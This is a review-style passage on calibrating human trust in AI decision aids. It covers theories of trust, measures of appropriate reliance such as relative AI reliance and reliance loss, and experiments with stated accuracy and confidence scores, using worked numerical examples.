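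In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI*, Schlicker and colleagues divide the process into steps that can each fail. Relevant cues have to exist and be available to the user, who then has to notice them and interpret them properly. Anna has never seen the app's error rate, which is a relevant cue, but she notices its polish, which is not. They add that one person's assessment influences other people's. If Anna recommends the app to her sister, her sister may think Anna's trust is based on experience when it began with the design.

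These theories barely cover how trust changes over months or years. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model of these changes, partly inspired by Gottman's research on couples. In passive calibration, each partner predicts how the other will perform, sees what happens and adjusts. In active calibration, a robot also estimates what its partner thinks of it. If the partner seems to expect too much or too little, the robot intervenes, for instance by explaining or apologising. This only works if the robot estimates its own abilities accurately, and de Visser and colleagues count a partner's misjudgement of itself as a form of miscalibration.

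De Visser and colleagues also propose that partners accumulate "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that affects how each interprets the other's later behaviour. A partner with plenty of goodwill may overlook a mistake that would badly damage a poor relationship. That helps if the mistake was a one-off, but if it was the first sign of a lasting fault, goodwill would prolong over-trust. An apology might also restore goodwill without improving the robot's performance. They deliberately left open how to measure trust, which makes the model flexible but harder to test.

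### Trust or mere reliance

Some philosophers argue that nobody can trust a machine. In this view, which Everett and colleagues summarise, trust depends on the other party's goodwill or response to commitments, and a machine has neither. People can rely on an app, but "people trust people, not technology". Reliance here means depending on something without expecting goodwill from it, rather than the behaviour of following advice. In the philosopher Annette Baier's example, we expect a stool to hold our weight, but we don't feel betrayed if it collapses, because we never thought it had intentions.

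Jacovi and colleagues reply that people do attribute intentions to AI, even though it is a tool. They define AI as automation to which people attribute intentions, and use "reliance" for other automation. Oddly, this means that Anna could trust a program that the engineer who built it only relies on.

Everett and colleagues distinguish whether AI can take part in a trusting relationship from whether people treat it as though it could. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or a number. This is a rather weak test, since nobody depends on a number to do a job. A ladder or a car's brakes would have been a better comparison, because people talk about trusting those without thinking these objects have good intentions.

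The objection need not rule out trust calibration, because an expectation that an app will give correct diagnoses can be too high or too low whether or not philosophers call it trust. The objection is more serious where users trust a machine to care about them, because a machine without goodwill has nothing for that trust to match. Everett and colleagues also report a concern that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility for harm from developers to the systems.

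### Benevolence and integrity

Most researchers who measure calibration compare trust with reliability, which captures only part of what people mean by trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's (1995) influential model of trust in organisations bases trust on ability, benevolence and integrity. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) explain in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* that these correspond to Lee and See's performance, purpose and process, respectively. A machine has no motives, but users can infer its purpose from the motives of its designers and of the employers who introduce it. Lucas and colleagues think people are too generous in these inferences, assuming that someone designed the machine to keep them safe even when its developers never considered their safety.

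An app could be right 90% of the time and still steer patients towards clinics that pay its owner. In most studies, a user who expected 90% accuracy would appear well calibrated. Everett and colleagues therefore distinguish performance trust from moral trust, which concerns whether a system seems ethical and sincere. They note that a widely used questionnaire on trust in automation puts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" on a single scale, so a change in the total could reflect either kind of trust. Leaving out moral trust may matter more for newer systems, because in a meta-analysis they cite, performance predicted trust in algorithms and automated vehicles better than trust in social robots and chatbots.

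Results can also be misleading when studies of trust leave out purpose and process. Several experimenters have found that explanations raise trust even in models that people should not rely on, and they usually call this over-trust. Liao and Sundar suggest that the explanations may have raised trust in the developers' intentions or in how the system works, rather than in its ability. If so, researchers can't tell from a single trust score whether participants misjudged the model's accuracy.

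Trust in a system's benevolence is hard to calibrate because benevolence has no obvious measure comparable to percentage correct. Contracts partly solve this, since researchers can test whether an app shares data or works equally well for people of different races. But Jacovi and colleagues point out that fairness has several formal measures and no system can satisfy them all, so someone still has to choose which to use.

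### What experiments could refute

Experiments can show that a definition of appropriate trust matters less than its supporters think, although they can't refute it. If it matters that people's expectations match a system's reliability, people whose expectations do match should make better decisions than equally skilled people whose expectations don't.

To test whether trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. Anna's case suggests a stricter version. Experimenters could bring two groups to the same level of trust, one through the app's record and the other through its design, and then secretly make the app less accurate. If both groups lost trust equally fast once they saw the errors, the origin of their trust would matter less than Jacovi and colleagues suppose. Experimenters would need to give participants time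 to notice the errors before measuring trust again.

Liao and Sundar's theory implies that a system's polish should sway patients more than doctors, and hurried people more than those with time to think. Equal effects would count against the theory. Schlicker and colleagues' account implies that people should judge a system more accurately when a relevant cue is easier to notice. If they didn't, the account could still be right, because they might have misinterpreted the cue. Experimenters would therefore have to check separately what participants noticed and how they interpreted it.

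Hoff and Bashir's layers are harder to refute because they cover almost anything that could affect trust. But they do imply that changing someone's workload or perceived risk can change their trust in an unchanged system.

De Visser and colleagues make a riskier prediction, that a robot that has built up goodwill will lose less trust after an error than one that hasn't. The opposite is quite possible, since people may feel more let down by a robot they had come to like. Visser and colleagues treat distrust as a separate dimension from trust. A warning that made people more vigilant without making them trust the system less would support this view. If vigilance never rose without an equal fall in trust, one scale would be enough to measure both trust and distrust.

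## How studies measure whether trust is calibrated

To judge whether someone's trust is calibrated, a researcher has to measure the trust, measure what the system can do, and compare the two. The comparison is the hardest part, because trust is an attitude that people can only describe, while reliability is a count of correct outputs. Some researchers compare ratings of trust between groups. Others, especially those who study decision aids, focus on which advice people follow.

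### Questionnaires

In the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues, the most common questionnaire was the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Sixteen studies used it. At least five studies used a scale by McKnight and colleagues that measures people's general disposition to trust, which describes the person more than the system. Other scales were made for a single kind of system, such as robots or automated cars. Some researchers wrote a single question of their own or asked participants to mark a point on a line.

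In a typical questionnaire, participants rate several statements and the researcher averages the ratings, so one careless answer matters less. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had people rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Ratings of the four statements were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89 out of a maximum of 1. But consistency doesn't establish what the statements measure, because a participant who liked the look of the program might have rated all four highly.

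Researchers also disagree about what to ask participants. Of the 45 articles reviewed in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, 13 gave no clear definition of trust. All but two of the 45 included questions about qualities such as competence or reliability, and 24 included questions about qualities such as care or benevolence. Two studies that both report an average trust of 5 may therefore have measured different attitudes.

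Wischnewski and colleagues conclude that trust and capability cannot be compared directly because they lie on different scales. Suppose a participant rates his trust in an aid at 5 out of 7, and the aid is right 80% of the time. The rating could be converted to 71% (five-sevenths) or, because the scale starts at 1, to 67% (two-thirds of the way up). Neither figure shows under-trust, because neither is the participant's estimate of how often the aid is right. He might expect 95% and give a 5 because he doubts the company's motives, or expect 60% and give a 5 because other programs he has used were worse.

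An experimenter could instead ask participants how many of the next 100 outputs will be correct and compare the answer with 80. This comparison is valid, but it tests only their belief about reliability, which is one part of trust.

### Three ways of comparing trust with capability

Wischnewski and colleagues identify three strategies for getting round this problem. Most often, researchers give people systems of different reliability and call trust calibrated if the more reliable systems get higher trust ratings. Chen and colleagues (2018), for example, gave participants phishing-warning systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable.

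Such a result shows only that people ranked the systems correctly. People who expected 85% from the worst system and 95% from the best would pass the test, even though they over-trust both, the worst by 25 points. Some studies in the survey found that people over-trusted unreliable systems and under-trusted reliable ones, which can also leave the ranking correct. Wischnewski and colleagues advise against relying on this measurement strategy.

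They prefer to correlate trust with reliability because they take a higher correlation to mean better calibration. But correlation has a similar weakness. The correlation would be perfect for a user who under-trusted every aid by 20 points, and for one whose expectations rose steadily with reliability but by far too little. Merritt and colleagues came closer to measuring calibration by looking at how much trust changes as reliability changes. Their measure would distinguish these two users, but they warn that someone whose trust changes dramatically may be overreacting.

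The remaining strategy is to work out how an ideal user would behave and measure how far people depart from that behavior. Wischnewski and colleagues found 18 papers that did this. Jensen and colleagues (2020) asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, which they could check themselves or leave to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for both speed and accuracy, so the experimenters could use the aid's reliability to calculate the ideal number of images to delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 images counted as over-trust and delegating 10 as under-trust.

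Unlike the other two strategies, this one can detect both too much trust and too little. But it measures reliance rather than trust, and a participant may delegate more images just to save effort. Researchers also can't tell from the number of images a participant delegates whether they were the right ones. The strategy also needs a system whose outputs users can accept or reject one by one. With a self-driving car, the experimenter can do little more than record when people take the wheel.

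### Counting switches

Researchers usually test whether people follow the right advice by having them answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used some version of this procedure.

Eight of the 22 experiments reported the agreement percentage, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. Eight reported the switch percentage, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. These measures don't account for whether the advice was correct, so they don't measure appropriate reliance.

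An invented example shows what they leave out. A user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI's help and changes her mind only when the AI disagrees with her.

| Before the user sees the advice | Cases | What she then does | Correct final decisions | Final decisions that match the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She and the AI are both right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI is right | 30 | Switches in 21 | 21 | 21 |
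| Only she is right | 12 | Holds firm in 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Neither is right | 8 | Keeps her answer | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | | 77 | 85 |

She would have been right in 62 cases on her own, and the AI alone is right in 80. With its help, she is right in 77. Her agreement percentage is 85%, and her switch percentage is 64% because she switches in 27 of the 42 disagreements.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that take correctness into account:

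- Relative AI reliance is the number of correct switches to the AI divided by the number of cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. Here it is 21/30, or 0.70.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of correct refusals to switch divided by the number of cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. Here it is 6/12, or 0.50.

Both ratios ignore the 58 cases where the person's initial answer matched the AI's, since nobody can tell from those whether she was relying on the AI or on herself. If both ratios were 1, she would get 50 + 30 + 12 = 92 cases right. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to reach this, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn.

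Neither ratio means much without the other. Someone who always switches scores 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people whose explanations only pointed to features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no examples. A researcher who reported only one ratio could have called the examples a success or a failure, depending on which one.

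Adding the two ratios also gives a simple check of whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches at random in 70% of disagreements will, on average, score 0.70 for relative AI reliance and 0.30 for relative self-reliance. The ratios of a person who can't tell good advice from bad should add up to about 1, whatever the rate of switching. The user in the example scores 1.20 in total, so she does somewhat better than chance.

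Applying the check to Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment leads to a different reading from theirs. They had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. In the group that got advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the two figures add up to only 1.01. These participants mostly kept their own answers, switching in 30% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 28% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right.

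The ratios also need a lot of data. Each participant judged 16 reviews, eight of them with wrong advice, and people alone were right a little over half the time. An individual's relative self-reliance was therefore probably calculated from four or five cases, which is enough for a group average but too few to assess one person.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object to asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice. Many people at work see the advice together with the case and never record an answer first. Someone who has just committed to an answer may also cling to it, so the experiment may change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

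### Why matching the AI's accuracy proves little

People can follow an AI about as often as it is right without their trust being calibrated. The user in the example agrees with the AI 85% of the time, and the AI is right 80% of the time, but she could have made much better or much worse decisions with the same rate of agreement. If all 27 of her switches had been to correct answers, she would have been right in 50 + 27 + 12 = 89 cases. If she had instead switched in all 12 cases where only she was right, and in 15 of the 30 where only the AI was right, she would have been right in 65.

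Schoeffer and colleagues work out the general limits for yes-or-no decisions. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%. For a person who can't tell right advice from wrong, the expected accuracy is

A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

where A is the share of advice the person follows and p is the AI's accuracy. With both at 70%, that comes to 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. Such a person would do better to follow the AI every time and get 70%, even though that would look like over-reliance.

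In the worked example, 80% agreement is the wrong target. A user who always chose correctly between her own answer and the AI's would agree with the AI in 88 cases, because the two agree from the start in 58 and she should switch in another 30. Schoeffer and colleagues generally treat agreement above the AI's accuracy as over-reliance. That makes sense if a person could catch all the AI's errors, but the user had made eight of those errors herself. By their rule she follows the AI too often, even though she follows it slightly less than she would if she always chose correctly.

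Changes in accuracy can be just as ambiguous. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who cannot judge the advice of the same 70% accurate AI and follow half of it, so they are right half the time. One kind of explanation makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of which is correct. Another makes them follow 90% of the advice, and they are wrong every time they overrule the AI. In both cases accuracy rises from 50% to 60%.

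Real experiments raise the same difficulty. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no evidence that explanations led people to follow correct advice more without also following wrong advice more. One would expect such gains if people simply listened more to an AI that was usually right.

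Even the word "over-reliance" covers several measures. The user in the example has three different scores for it:

| How researchers calculate over-reliance | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers that match wrong advice, as a share of all wrong advice | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Harmful switches, as a share of cases where only the person was first right | 6 of 12 | 50% |
| Harmful switches, as a share of all initial disagreements | 6 of 42 | 14% |

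The measure in the top row ignores people's initial judgments. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view, and ten of their 22 experiments use it. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who define the middle row as 1 minus relative self-reliance. The bottom row uses a formula from Raees and Papangelis's appendix. Two further experiments follow Cabitza and colleagues (2023), who ask whether the AI's influence on people helped or harmed them. Thirteen experiments report a measure they call over-reliance, but readers can't compare the percentages without checking which numerator and denominator each team used.

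### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

The usual definitions can lead to contradictory diagnoses. If people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet researchers who look at individual decisions often find that most of the errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people followed it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this happens because researchers confuse following the AI too often or too seldom overall with following it in the wrong cases.

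Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare her results with those of an imaginary rational decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers and makes the best use of the available information. For the worked example, assume that this information is enough to reveal who is right every time:

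| Decision-maker | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Always follows the better of the two, here the AI (the baseline) | 80 |
| Chooses rationally in every case (the benchmark) | 92 |
| Chooses rationally but must switch exactly 27 times, as the user did | 89 |
| The actual user | 77 |

The rational decision-maker switches in 30 of the 42 disagreements, a reliance level of 71%. The user's level is 64%, so she under-relies. She loses 92 − 89 = 3 correct decisions by under-relying, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses another 89 − 77 = 12 by switching in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is also 12 here, to get 0.25 and 1.00. Helping this user recognise the AI's errors could therefore gain her 12 correct decisions, compared with at most 3 from persuading her to trust it more.

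Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which participants answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations hadn't improved results because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, so lowering everyone's trust would have barely improved results.

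They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained little from a human opinion. People's failure to beat the AI in a task like that reflects the task more than their calibration.

The method's weak point is its benchmark. If a rational user knows only that the AI is right in 30 of 42 disagreements, and nothing about a case hints at who is right, they would follow the AI every time and score 80. The ideal reliance level would then be 100% instead of 71%. How a user is judged therefore depends on how much anyone could have worked out from the cases, which is hard to know when every hotel review is different. Guo and colleagues estimate this in two ways. One treats the correct answer to each case as knowable, which sets the benchmark too high and exaggerates people's failure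 to distinguish when the AI is right. The other groups similar cases, which sets the benchmark too low. Their main results use the high estimate, but they report that the low one led to the same conclusions.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

Counting correct decisions treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose that in all 42 disagreements the AI calls a scan clear while the user suspects a tumour, and that a missed tumour does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If she always follows the AI, she misses 12 tumours, which do as much harm as 120 false alarms. If she always overrules it, she raises 30 false alarms. If she can't tell which cases the AI gets wrong, she should overrule it every time, even though it is right in most of the disagreements. Her relative AI reliance would then be 0, which most researchers would interpret as severe under-reliance.

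Guo and colleagues avoid this by measuring lost payoffs, which can weight some mistakes more than others. Their method also gives little weight to mistakes that hardly affect the expected result. If a person and an AI are equally likely to be right, for example, any level of reliance has the same expected result, so no level is excessive.

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, go further and define miscalibration itself as lost reward. Their "trust calibration distance" after a series of decisions is

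T = G − g

where G is the total reward that the best possible decisions would have earned and g is what the team actually earned. In the worked example, with one point per correct decision, T is 23. Eight of those points come from the cases where the user and the AI were both wrong, so she could only have earned them by rejecting an answer that both had given. Henrique and Santos say the distance doesn't depend on how good the individual members are. But a team whose members share many errors will find it harder to reach zero, however sensibly they weigh each other's advice.

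This distance is only known afterwards, so Henrique and Santos also built an indicator to use beforehand. It relies on a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options using information about each case and learns from the rewards. The algorithm estimates the best answer from the details of the case and the opinions of the person and the AI, then marks any opinion that differs from its estimate as one not to trust. On data from three earlier sets of experiments, its choices earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original participants had. Those participants never saw the indicator, so this is what they would have gained if they had always followed it. In practice, people could also trust the indicator too much or too little.

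Another problem is that participants may not feel the stakes. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer on top of a fixed fee of €5.83. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Wischnewski and colleagues cite two experiments with different results. Chen and colleagues (2021) found that people considered a system less trustworthy when the possible outcome was more severe, while Yin and colleagues found no effect of stakes on trust.

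### Measuring only once

An average over a whole session can hide over-trust in the first half and under-trust in the second. A pooled count of switches can hide them too.

A rating at the end of the session doesn't solve this, because it also depends on how the system's reliability changed along the way. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a system that fell from perfect to 80% reliability as less reliable than one that was 80% reliable throughout. When reliability rose, their judgements didn't rise as far. The survey also cites Yang and colleagues, who found that ratings during the task reflected trust better than a rating at the end. But frequent questions interrupt the task, which is one reason researchers still use single-question ratings despite their lower precision.

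According to Raees and Papangelis, experiments on reliance also mostly measure it in one-off interactions, and few follow how it develops as people gain experience or the system changes.

### When ratings and behaviour disagree

People's ratings of a system only roughly predict what they do with its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

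An intervention can also change behaviour without changing trust ratings. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had influenced the AI's classification of a hotel review, relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance stayed about the same. Average trust on the questionnaire was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it.

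The ratings could still be right, because participants rated the AI as a whole, after the last review, while the ratios depend on what they did with particular pieces of advice. Someone can learn to spot an AI's good suggestions without changing her overall opinion of it. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore object to researchers who call reliance a "behavioral trust measure". They use "reliance" only for following or overruling advice, as Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux did in their 2021 survey of methods for evaluating trust in AI-assisted decisions. Henrique and Santos use reliance as a stand-in for trust because, they say, nobody has a definitive way to measure what people think of their teammates. Their results are about decisions and don't show whether anyone's trust was calibrated.

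One advantage of questionnaires is that researchers can use them when no answer is clearly right. Counts of switches and errors only work if researchers know whether the advice was correct and users either accept or reject it. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI often meets neither condition. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter, keeps nine of its sentences and rewrites the tenth has neither accepted its advice nor rejected it, and researchers have not yet agreed on how to score this.

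## Experiments with decision aids: telling users how reliable the advice is

If people misjudge how reliable a decision aid is, an obvious remedy is to tell them. Designers can state the aid's overall accuracy or attach a confidence score to each piece of advice. In experiments, both kinds of information change how much people trust an aid, but they improve decisions less often.

### Answer, advice, answer again

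Most of these experiments use the procedure from the previous section, in which a participant answers alone, sees the aid's advice and answers again. In a stricter version, the participant must decide whether to delegate the question to the aid before seeing its answer.

In this procedure, experimenters know the right answers and have the participant's own answer on record, so they can tell whether the advice made each decision better or worse. They can also give every group identical advice and vary only what people learn about it. If one group then follows the advice more often, the information must be the reason.

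The procedure also leaves out much of what happens at work. Participants, who are rarely experts, decide from a few facts in a table and can't order another test or ask a colleague. To get enough errors to study, experimenters often pick cases on which the aid does worse than usual, which makes following it look riskier than it would be in practice.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people, guessed whether one of them wanted to see the other again, saw a model's guess and could then change their own. The experimenters told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data.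 All four figures were true, because the experimenters had built four models with those accuracies that made the same predictions on these 40 dates.

People who were told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who were told 60% or 70%, or were given no figure. After judging 20 dates, participants learned their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. Before this feedback, the stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, but afterwards it accounted for only 1.4%.

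In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. After a perfect record, people who had been told the model was 90% accurate still followed it more than people who had been told 60%, but after the poor record Yin and colleagues could no longer detect a difference. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracies were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and they still affected how much people followed the model after a poor record. People also seemed to compare the model's record with their own, and generally trusted it more if it had done better than they had.

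Participants probably gave the record too much weight. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run can easily score from 60% to 95% on 20 cases. The experimenters had tested their models on 500 people, enough to estimate accuracy to within a few percentage points. But a stated figure is that reliable only if the new cases resemble those tested, and users often can't know whether they do.

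In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy, but better understanding did not necessarily improve their reliance on the system or their results.

Telling users an aid's overall accuracy helps most when the aid is far more accurate than they are. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Seeing the model's answers raised their accuracy by more than 20% in relative terms, and being told that the model performed strongly raised it further. The model was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so following it more often was bound to help. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) points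 out that people accepted more of the model's wrong answers as well as more of its correct ones, so the statement had persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad.

### Confidence in a particular answer

Knowing how confident an aid is in the current case should help users decide when to doubt it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural-network aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw continually updated information about its confidence.

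The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their initial response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Few studies in this field combine expert participants, a realistic task and an outcome as concrete as a stall. The groups were small, though, and the display may have worked partly by keeping pilots alert, apart from any effect on their trust.

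Zhang and colleagues looked for the same benefit by showing 72 online workers profiles from the 1994 US census and asking whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants practised on 20 profiles and then judged 40, earning five cents for a correct final answer and losing two for a wrong one. Half of them saw a confidence score, which said the model was "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. Separately, half saw the model's answer before deciding whether to use it, and the others had to decide without seeing it. After every profile, participants learned whether they and the model had been right.

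The model was right 84% of the time on ordinary test data. To get enough uncertain cases, the experimenters drew equal numbers from five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%, which lowered its accuracy to 75%. Participants working without the model were right 65% of the time.

Trust followed the scores. Without them, people used the model's answer about equally often whether it was nearly certain or close to guessing. With them, people used it much more when its confidence was above 80%, and this held for blind delegation too. Yet final decisions were no more accurate with scores than without. There were only 36 people with scores and 36 without, so the experiment could have missed a gain of two or three percentage points, but nothing in the results suggested a large one. (A follow-up with explanations in place of scores found no benefit either.)

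### When person and system make the same mistakes

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people gained nothing because the profiles that were hard for the model were hard for them too. In an invented example, an AI gives 50 answers with high confidence scores, of which 45 are right, and 50 with low scores, of which 30 are right. Clara and David are each right in 70 of the 100 cases on their own, but Clara finds the same cases hard as the AI does. Both use the scores as a designer would hope, following the AI when its score is high and their own judgement when it is low.

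| Decision-maker | Correct when the AI's score is high | Correct when the AI's score is low | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 75 |
| Clara alone | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 70 |
| David alone | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70 |
| Clara, using the scores | 45 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 73 |
| David, using the scores | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 80 |

When the scores are high, Clara is nearly as accurate as the AI and mostly agrees with it already, so following it gets her only three more correct answers. When the scores are low, she trusts herself and is wrong in 22 cases, while the AI is wrong in 20, so she gets two fewer right than if she had ignored the scores and always followed the AI. David responds to the scores in the same way but gets five more right than the AI, because he is more accurate than it is on the low-score cases. A low score indicates that the AI may well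 be wrong, but not whether the user is more likely to be right.

The overlap also limits what any display could achieve. Someone choosing between her own answer and the AI's can be right only if at least one of them is right, so her accuracy can't exceed

1 − P(both wrong)

where P(both wrong) is the share of cases on which both err. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model was wrong in 25% of cases and people in 35%. If people had been wrong every time the model was, the limit would have been 75%, which is what the model achieved alone. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 9% of cases, and the limit would have been 91%.

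There was good reason to expect overlap, because participants and the model drew on much the same knowledge. The experimenters had given participants statistics from the model's training data, such as how many people in each occupation earned over $50,000. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. The experimenters also told half of them a person's marital status while hiding it from the model, but this lowered the model's accuracy on test data by only one point and gave participants little advantage.

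Zhang and colleagues suggest overlap as a possible explanation but leave it to others to test. It would fit the contrast with the pilots, who could feel and see how the aircraft responded to their actions. If the aid lacked some of that information, a warning that it was unsure gave the pilots a reason to use their own knowledge.

### Estimating the person's chances too

If a low score helps only people who would do better on their own, a system could try to identify those people. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimated both the AI's and the user's chance of being right on each case. They could not rely on users' stated confidence, because a small preliminary study found no relation between people's confidence and their accuracy.

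They used the same income task, with five facts about each person. The system builds its estimate in steps:

1. The user judges 20 profiles without help.
2. The system fits a decision tree to the answers and turns it into if-then rules, such as one predicting a high income for older married people with degrees.
3. The user corrects any rules that don't match how she decides.
4. For each new profile, the system finds the ten most similar ones with known incomes, applies the user's rules to them and checks how often the rules are right.

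The estimate gives less weight to profiles that are less similar. It is the average, over the ten profiles, of

w × c + (1 − w) × 0.5, with w = 2 / (2 + d)

where c is 1 if the user's rules give the right answer and 0 if they don't, and d measures how different the profile is from the new one. Suppose the rules are right on eight of the ten. If all ten are close matches, with d at 0.5, then w is 0.8 and the user's estimated chance is 74%. If they are poor matches, with d at 6, then w is 0.25 and the estimate falls to 58%, closer to a coin toss.

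In a test with 30 people, the revised rules correctly predicted 81% of their later answers. Ma and colleagues then looked at cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Comparing the two estimates identified which was right 76% of the time, versus 67% for trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%.

They also tried three ways of using the estimates. One interface showed the user's and the AI's chances of being right side by side on gauges, with the AI's answer below. Another made users answer before seeing the advice if they seemed more likely than the AI to be right, and otherwise showed the advice immediately. A third hid the AI's answer when the user seemed more likely to be right, and showed only an explanation. Of the 293 people who completed the experiment, 289 passed the attention checks. Each participant judged 20 new profiles, on which the AI was right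 70% of the time.

| What participants saw | Final decisions correct |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and its confidence score | 72.0% |
| AI's answer and both estimated chances | 75.8% |
| Advice delayed when the person seemed better | 76.7% |
| Advice hidden when the person seemed better | 75.4% |

Confidence scores alone again failed to help. People using the new interfaces did better than both the AI alone and unaided people, mainly because they accepted wrong advice less often. The gain over confidence scores was at most about five percentage points, or one more correct answer in 20, and only the gain from delayed advice was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Hiding advice also made people miss some correct answers.

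It is unclear how much of the gain came from the personal estimates. Delaying or hiding advice makes people think for themselves, so doing it at random might also have helped, but no group received advice that way. The gauges avoid this problem, but 15 of the 59 people who saw them said they ignored them. Ma and colleagues also warn that a doctor could become too sure of her own diagnosis if the system overestimated her ability. The method would also be harder to apply in medicine because few radiologists could write down rules for how they read a scan.

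### When the stated confidence is wrong

All of these designs assume that the confidence scores are reliable. Model calibration is the match between those scores and how often the system is right. A well-calibrated system is right on four in five of the answers it scores at 80%, so some confident answers will be wrong even if the calibration is perfect. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong on two of the ten profiles with high scores. People who saw only the AI's confidence did worse on those two than people who saw the gauges or got delayed advice.

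Confidence scores can also be systematically wrong, and neural networks in particular tend to be overconfident. To study how inflated scores affect people, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, gave 1,224 participants the speed-dating task with models that made the same predictions but showed some participants scores between 50% and 80% and others scores between 80% and 100%. In half of the groups, the model was right on only 55% of the first 20 dates, so the high scores overstated its accuracy by at least 25 percentage points.

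Before learning the model's record, participants who saw the inflated scores thought its answers about seven points more likely to be correct than those who saw the low ones. But the evidence that they followed its answers more often was weak, and they did not report trusting it more. Stating the model's accuracy as 90% instead of 60% changed people's beliefs less, but it raised the share of disagreements in which they switched to the model's answer by 5.5 points.

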